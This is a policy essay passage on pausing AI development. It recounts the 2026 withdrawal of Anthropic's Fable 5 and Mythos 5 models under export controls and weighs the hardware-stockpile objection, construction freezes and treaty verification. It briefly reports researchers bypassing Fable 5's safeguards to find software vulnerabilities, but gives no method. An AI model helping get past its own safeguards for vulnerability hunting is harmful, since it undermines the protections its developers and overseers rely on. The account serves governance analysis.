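The federal government has already shown that it can take an AI model off the market quickly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from using them, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026). The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

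The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's own account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), reports that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic still trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and both models returned on July 1, though Mythos 5 was available only to selected organizations.

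*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. The federal government did not need a new law or a state's permission for any of this, and companies could not avoid it by moving to Texas.

The withdrawal halted release but did not limit compute. Anthropic still had the models, and the order did not stop it from training others. The pause was also short because the complaint was narrow. Engineers could block a particular trick, and government testers could check the result within weeks. A similar fix and test could not meet a demand to prove that a superintelligence would be safe.

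The episode is more useful as a lesson in procedure. Anthropic noted afterward that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a flaw like this, and it asked for a lasting and transparent process. The company has an obvious interest in predictable rules, but a longer pause would need them even more, because a government that can withdraw a model without publishing its conditions for doing so can also restore it that way.

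### The stockpile problem

A common objection to pausing is that unused hardware would pile up. If a treaty capped training but companies kept making chips and building data centers, developers could use all that hardware at once when the cap ended. AI might then improve faster than if nobody had paused, leaving safety researchers less time to study each step.

The stockpile could be large. The record for the most powerful AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If that continued through a three-year cap, the largest site at the end would have about 12 times the power of the largest at the start, and better chips. The Bitcoin network's recovery after China's ban is a small-scale example of stockpiled hardware returning to use, since it came partly from idle machines starting up again.

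The stockpiling objection is weaker than it appears, because companies build data centers to make money. If they could not train larger models, they would need fewer chips, though demand from people using existing models might keep many chip factories busy. And a stockpile is dangerous only if the pause ends all at once. Officials could raise the limit in steps, for example from 10^24 to 3 × 10^24 operations, and study the new models before raising it again.

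A freeze on construction leaves a smaller stockpile of computing capacity than a cap on training does. Under the Sanders bill, companies could neither open new sites nor upgrade old ones, so when the freeze ended they could get building permits again but would have no new data centers ready to use. During the freeze, however, developers could still train ever larger models by running their existing equipment for longer.

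Scher and colleagues consider a related danger, that a country might break the treaty and race to build a superintelligence with chips it already owns. If governments destroyed the existing chips and the factories that make them, a cheater might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues reject this option because it would also deprive everyone of today's AI. They rely instead on inspectors to notice a violation and on other governments to act in time. Raising the limit in steps would require the same trust, since each government would know that the other had enough chips to skip some of the steps.
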